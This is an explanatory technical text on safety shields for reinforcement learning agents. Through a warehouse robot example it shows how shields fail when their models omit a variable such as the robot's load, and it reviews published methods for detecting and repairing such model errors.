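Suppose the forklift is two moves away from the crossing and the model contains only one-step crossings. The forklift can't arrive in one step, so the shield computes a worst-case risk of zero and permits the crossing. But a loaded robot is still in the crossing on the second step, when the forklift can reach it. The proof that the robot will never collide no longer applies, and the shield can't replace it with a probability of collision. If the driver always heads straight for the crossing, every loaded crossing that starts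 with the forklift in this position ends in a collision.

A missing transition removes the guarantee from a worst-case model even if the transition is rare, whereas a small error in a transition probability changes the risk in a probabilistic model by a limited amount. A rare missing transition may still do little harm in practice. If the environment makes a move outside the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it does so within $T$ steps with probability at most $T\varepsilon$, and the original proof holds until then. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the probability of a violation in 1,000 steps is therefore at most 0.1.

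To use this limit, the designer needs to know how often the environment does something the model rules out. At the crossing, this frequency depends on how often the robot carries a load, so a value of $\varepsilon$ measured with the wandering robot would be too low for the trained one.

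## Detecting and repairing a fragment that leaves out too much

You can't tell from the positions recorded before training that the load matters in version B of the warehouse. But once the trained robot is running, software can keep comparing what happens with what the fragment predicts.

### Checking each transition against the model

If the model specifies which transitions are possible, observing one that it rules out proves it wrong. ModelPlex, a method in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, can detect this by turning a proved model into monitors that run alongside the agent. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes two kinds. A controller monitor checks an action before the agent takes it. A model monitor compares the states before and after the action, and if it accepts the pair, a proof guarantees that the model allows that transition.

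In a worst-case model where every crossing takes one step, the first loaded crossing sets off the model monitor, because the robot is still on the crossing after one step. If the forklift started two moves away, this warning may come too late, because the forklift can hit the robot on the next step. If it started ten moves away, the operators learn about the error without a collision. It therefore makes sense to have the robot try every kind of crossing while the forklift is parked.

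A model monitor is much less useful for a probabilistic model. The fragment with 900 position pairs allows a crossing to end in a collision or on the far side, and every real crossing ends in one of these two ways. Only the frequencies are wrong, so the software has to count how often each outcome occurs.

### Counting long crossings instead of collisions

The obvious thing to count is collisions. The fragment gives every crossing a risk of 0.118, while the real risk for a loaded robot is 0.19. A one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference after

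$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.118\times 0.882}+0.842\sqrt{0.19\times 0.81}}{0.19-0.118}\right)^2 \approx 143$$

loaded crossings. About 27 of them end in collisions, so this check needs many of the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

The length of a crossing gives a much earlier sign that the fragment leaves out too much. The fragment treats a crossing as a single action and does not predict its length, but the original logs contain the times. Among crossings that did not end in a collision on the first step, 20 per cent took two steps, because the robot was loaded on 20 per cent of its crossings and such a collision is equally likely with and without a load. If the robot were still loaded that often, three two-step crossings in a row would have a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$. The trained robot is loaded on 95 per cent of its crossings, so its first three will usually all take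 two steps. On average, fewer than one collision occurs during those three crossings.

However, an alarm that goes off after any three long crossings in a row would eventually do so by chance, even if nothing had changed. A running score limits this risk. The score starts at 1, and after each crossing the software multiplies it by the probability of that result if 95 per cent of crossings are long, divided by its probability if 20 per cent are. A long crossing therefore multiplies the score by $0.95/0.2 = 4.75$ and a short one by $0.05/0.8 = 0.0625$. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100, which three long crossings at the start are enough to cause, since they bring it to 107. If the old proportion of 20 per cent still holds, the score stays the same on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The designer doesn't need to know the new proportion in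 advance, since a poor guess only delays the alarm. But the score can fall very low while the robot behaves as before, so the software should reset it to 1 whenever the policy changes. Each reset can raise the chance of a false alarm by up to 1 percentage point.

This alarm shows only that the crossings have changed, which would be harmless if long crossings were no more dangerous than short ones. But it justifies stopping the robot and looking for the cause before there are 27 collisions.

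The software already reads the full state for the learner, so it can also log variables that the shield ignores. Suppose the robot makes twelve crossings, six of them long, and the log shows a load on exactly those six. If shelf contents varied at random, the chance that the contents of a given shelf position would match the long crossings this closely is at most 1 in 924. With 20 shelf positions to check, the chance that any of them matches is about 2 per cent. In practice, shelf contents change as the robot works and may be related to the load, so a few trials with the load set at random are still worthwhile. If the cause isn't logged, as with a damp patch on the floor, the alarm may still go off, but the logs won't show why.

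### Two ways to repair the warehouse fragment

Once the designer knows that the load matters, they can add it to the fragment or assume the worst load everywhere. With a limit of 0.15, the results are:

| Fragment | States | Risk, empty | Risk, loaded | Crossings permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, average risk | 900 | 0.118 | 0.118 | All |
| Positions and load | 1,800 | 0.10 | 0.19 | Empty only |
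| Positions, worst load | 900 | 0.19 | 0.19 | None |

Adding the load to the fragment may not require any new collisions. If the original logs include the load, the designer can use it to separate the 1,000 recorded crossings. The 95 per cent intervals for the collision risk are then roughly 0.08 to 0.12 for an empty robot and 0.14 to 0.25 for a loaded one. If the shield uses the upper limits, it still permits empty crossings and blocks loaded ones. If the logs contain only positions and times, the designer can still infer the load for most crossings from how long they took.

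Assuming the worst load is quicker than building the larger fragment. The designer uses the widening described earlier to change only the risk of each crossing. The robot then never crosses, although it could do so within the limit when empty. This is a reasonable emergency measure until the larger fragment is ready.

Neither repair lets the robot carry parcels over this crossing. The real risk of crossing is 0.19, which is above the limit, and changing the model cannot lower it. The operators have to find another route, make the robot wait until the forklift is further away, or accept a higher limit. With a limit of 0.20, both repairs would permit every crossing and the smaller fragment would be good enough.

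### Keeping several candidate models

A person changes the model in these repairs. Several methods change it automatically while the agent learns, but they differ in what they can change. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* re-estimates only the model's probabilities, so it could never distinguish loaded robots from empty ones.

Fulton and Platzer's method starts with several complete models instead of one, each with its own controller monitor and model monitor. At every step, the algorithm discards the models whose monitors reject the latest transition. The agent may then take only actions that are safe in all the remaining models. As the number of models falls, the agent can usually choose from more actions.

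Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the original models is accurate. The accurate model is consistent with every real transition, so the algorithm never discards it and permits only actions that are safe in it. An active version of the algorithm favours safe actions whose results will rule out some of the models. If, for each wrong model, every state has a safe action that can rule it out, the probability that the model remains falls to zero over time.

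The designer can produce the candidates by changing an existing model together with its safety proof. Fulton and Platzer give several ways to do this, such as adding a disturbance to the motion or turning a fixed obstacle into a moving one. They tested the algorithm on a cruise control system in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes compared with their earlier single-model method. This is good evidence for the case the theorem covers, where the right model is among the candidates.

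The warehouse example shows what can happen when none of the candidate models is correct. Suppose every crossing takes one step in one model and two steps in the other. While both models remain, the robot may cross only if the forklift is at least three moves away. Then an empty robot crosses in one step, and the algorithm discards the two-step model. It now lets a loaded robot cross with the forklift two moves away, which can end in a collision. The loaded crossing takes more than one step, so it rules out the one-step model too, and no models are left. In the published algorithm, an action is available if it is allowed under every remaining model, so with no models left, every action is available. A real system should stop the robot at that point.

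A third candidate, in which empty robots take one step and loaded robots take two, would prevent the collision. It is consistent with the empty crossing and requires the forklift to be three moves away for a loaded one. The algorithm can therefore detect that the load matters, but only if the designer suspected this, included the load in a candidate, and gave the monitors access to it.

### Bounds that tighten during use

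The more recent *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with a single model containing unknown quantities. An expert declares these unknowns and proves the shield safe for every value within their bounds. During use, the software tightens the bounds by statistical inference from noisy measurements. A further condition ensures that tightening the bounds never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe.

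One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. Let $\underline\theta$ be the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. At speed $v$ and with full braking command $B$, the shield allows a stopping distance of

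$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)}.$$

For a train at 20 m/s with $B = 1$ m/s², the cautious bounds $\underline\theta = 0.5$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$ give a braking distance of 500 m. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, the distance falls to 227 m and the train can keep its speed for longer.

The unknowns can also be functions. In another version of the example, the slope of the track is an unknown function of position, but the expert knows how quickly it can change. A measurement in one place then narrows the range of possible slopes nearby, and this range widens with distance.

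These guarantees are probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and they depend on the form of the model. If heavy freight reduced $\theta$ from 0.9 to 0.5, $\theta$ would not be constant. Measurements from an empty train could tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, and the shield would then allow 227 m for a loaded train that needs 417 m. The original 500 m would have been enough, so learning would have made the shield less safe. The method can learn how much the load matters if the expert writes $\theta$ as a function of the load, but it cannot add the load to the model as a new variable.

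### Learning new states from past observations

The methods so far work with states or formulas that someone has written down. Automata learning can create new states from the agent's history. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use it to build a shield with no initial model, in a loop of three steps:

1. The agent explores for 1,000 episodes under the current shield. The initial shield permits everything.
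2. A hand-written function reduces each recorded state to the details taken to be relevant to safety, and a learning algorithm builds an MDP from the reduced records.
3. The software computes a new shield from this MDP, and the agent goes back to exploring.

The learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, arranges the recorded sequences in a tree. Each node stands for one history of observations and actions, and the tree records how often each continuation followed. The algorithm then merges nodes with the same current observation unless their continuations differ by a statistically significant amount. Two situations that look the same now can therefore remain separate states if their histories lead to different results.

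This could recover the load in version B. If every shelf is full, a robot that has just visited one is always loaded, so the positions alone determine the load. The algorithm can then keep "at the crossing after visiting a shelf" separate from "at the crossing after a delivery". But it merges the two by default, and it needs about 240 crossings of each kind to distinguish a risk of 0.10 from one of 0.19. Until then, it produces the same kind of average as before.

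If some shelves are empty and the record doesn't show which, the same recorded history can end with the robot loaded or empty. The learned MDP cannot distinguish these two cases, because its format requires the current state, action and next observation to determine the next state. Automata learning can find a missing variable if past observations reveal its value, but not if the record contains no evidence of it.

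Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grids with slippery tiles and pits, using three layouts in eight sizes and repeating each experiment 30 times. The reduced record contained the type of terrain and the directions of neighbouring pits but not the agent's coordinates. In the zigzag layout, slippery tiles lie next to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the smaller zigzag grids. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still could not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. In a layout where agents could choose paths further from the pits, the shield hardly affected rewards or violations.

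The number of violations under the shield also varied widely between runs in the largest zigzag grid, up to the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned MDPs lacked safety-relevant information, and they leave closer investigation to later work. It would be useful to know whether the coordinates omitted this information or the algorithm merged states too readily, because more data would fix only the merging.

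### When one history has two outcomes

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) adapts RPNI, an algorithm that merges states unless the data contradict the merge. With little data, RPNI can merge a safe state with a dangerous one, and the shield then blocks actions that the agent needs to try. The adapted version merges two states only if the record contains a long enough sequence that continues from both. It also treats untried actions as safe so that the agent can explore.

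Waga and colleagues tested this shield on seven tasks, with 30 runs each. In all seven, it led on average to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than ordinary reinforcement learning. The reduction was about 77 per cent in a car-racing task. In a grid with another robot moving at random, the number of these episodes fell from about 6,996 to 5,623. However, the policies chosen at the end were not always safer. In that grid, 73 per cent of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour for shielded learning, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary learning. The researchers attribute this to the shield blocking useful exploration when it generalises from bad outcomes.

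The safety theorem requires the learned model to allow everything the real system can do and to predict the right outputs. The agent's early experience does not ensure this, since any action it has not tried may be dangerous.

The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's observed action are fixed. Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from their test environments. In the warehouse, the forklift's moves would be the environment's actions. If both vehicles made exactly the same moves in two runs, but the robot crossed in one step in one run and two in the other, the records would violate this assumption, and something outside the record must have made the difference. Such conflicts can therefore be used to detect missing variables in deterministic systems, but a real warehouse has enough randomness to produce many of them by chance.

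### Replacing the fragment with a neural network

A designer can avoid choosing variables by training a neural network to predict what will happen. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) calls this latent shielding. The agent learns a world model, a network that compresses past observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. A further output predicts whether a state violates the safety specification.

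Before each action, the software simulates a fixed number of futures in the world model, using the agent's policy for the later steps. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold, it checks other actions until it finds a safe one. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

The network is more likely than a hand-written fragment to account for the load, though nothing guarantees that it will. It receives the agent's full observations and retains information from earlier ones, so it can detect a load that is visible in the camera image or infer one from an earlier pick-up. To learn which states are unsafe, it needs a label at every step showing whether a violation has occurred, and enough examples of violations. He and colleagues let the agent explore without the shield at the start of training, when it knows least, because an untrained network could mark every state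 as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

This also gives up much of the saving that motivated the fragment. The network learns to predict images and rewards as well as violations, so its internal state may encode parcels, lighting and anything else that helps with those predictions. It is closer to a compressed full model than to a model of only the safety-relevant dynamics.

He et al. say that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields. The network's prediction errors have no proven limit, and the software checks only a sample of possible futures. Sampling would cause mistakes even with a perfect network. With ten simulated futures and a threshold of 0.15, the software blocks a crossing if at least two of them contain a collision. If a loaded robot's real collision risk is 0.19, the software would have a 41 per cent chance of permitting a crossing that it should block.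 With 1,000 futures, that chance falls below 0.1 per cent, but the network's prediction errors remain.

He et al. report that latent shielding reduced unsafe actions during training and achieved test results comparable to those of earlier shields. It is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody can write a model, but it is a poor substitute for a fragment with the right variables.

### Repairing the specification when an assumption fails

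A shield's specification often contains assumptions about the environment as well as requirements for the agent. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks the assumptions at every step and rewrites the specification when one fails. The specifications are in GR(1), a part of temporal logic that can express what must never happen and what must keep happening. Software can compute a controller efficiently from a GR(1) specification.

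When an assumption fails, the software pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed sequence of events. It then tests whether the agent can still meet all its requirements. If it can't, the software finds how the environment could force a failure and uses this to weaken the requirements as well. Finally, it computes a new shield.

In one test, a controller runs a pump in a mine. It must pump when the water is high and stop when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the software drops the assumption and finds that no controller can meet both requirements. It then limits the pumping requirement to times without methane.

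Agents trained under the original assumption and then faced conditions that broke it. The table shows average results over ten training runs for the learning agents:

| Controller | Reward | Share of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1018 | 1.00 |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| Learner, original shield | −747 | 0.00 |
| Learner, shield repaired during use | −765 | 1.00 |

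The original shield in this table lets the agent's action through when no action meets both requirements. The repaired shield succeeded in every episode and reduced reward only slightly. But Georgescu and colleagues measure success against the repaired requirements, so high water during a methane leak does not count as a failure. The result shows the software repaired the specification consistently, but a person still has to decide whether the weaker requirement is acceptable.

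In a version of the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen falls twice as fast once it drops to 48 of 64 units. A shield built on the original rate failed in every test episode. After the software dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers in two of the depth zones, the repaired shield always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen. The software can detect this change with 48 units left, which leaves plenty of time to respond. A robot that detects only halfway across that its crossing takes two steps has much less time, and pausing it there would make matters worse.

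The Seaquest repair also shows that the method can't add missing variables to a specification. The repair log refers to a variable called `faster_rate`, which the specification already contained along with the assumption that it would stay false. The software only had to remove that assumption. In the warehouse, it could weaken "a crossing takes one step" to "a crossing takes one or two steps". This is the worst-load repair in a model without probabilities, so the shield would treat an empty robot as if it might be loaded. The software could make the number of steps depend on the load only if the specification already included the load.

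The software also cannot check some assumptions. No finite record can disprove an assumption such as "methane will always clear eventually", because the methane might still clear later. Georgescu and colleagues suggest issuing a warning if it has not cleared for a long time.

The log can still help an engineer find a missing variable, because it records which assumption failed and the state at that moment. If "a crossing takes one step" fails several times and the full logs show that the robot was carrying a load each time, the engineer can add the load to the fragment and let empty robots cross again.
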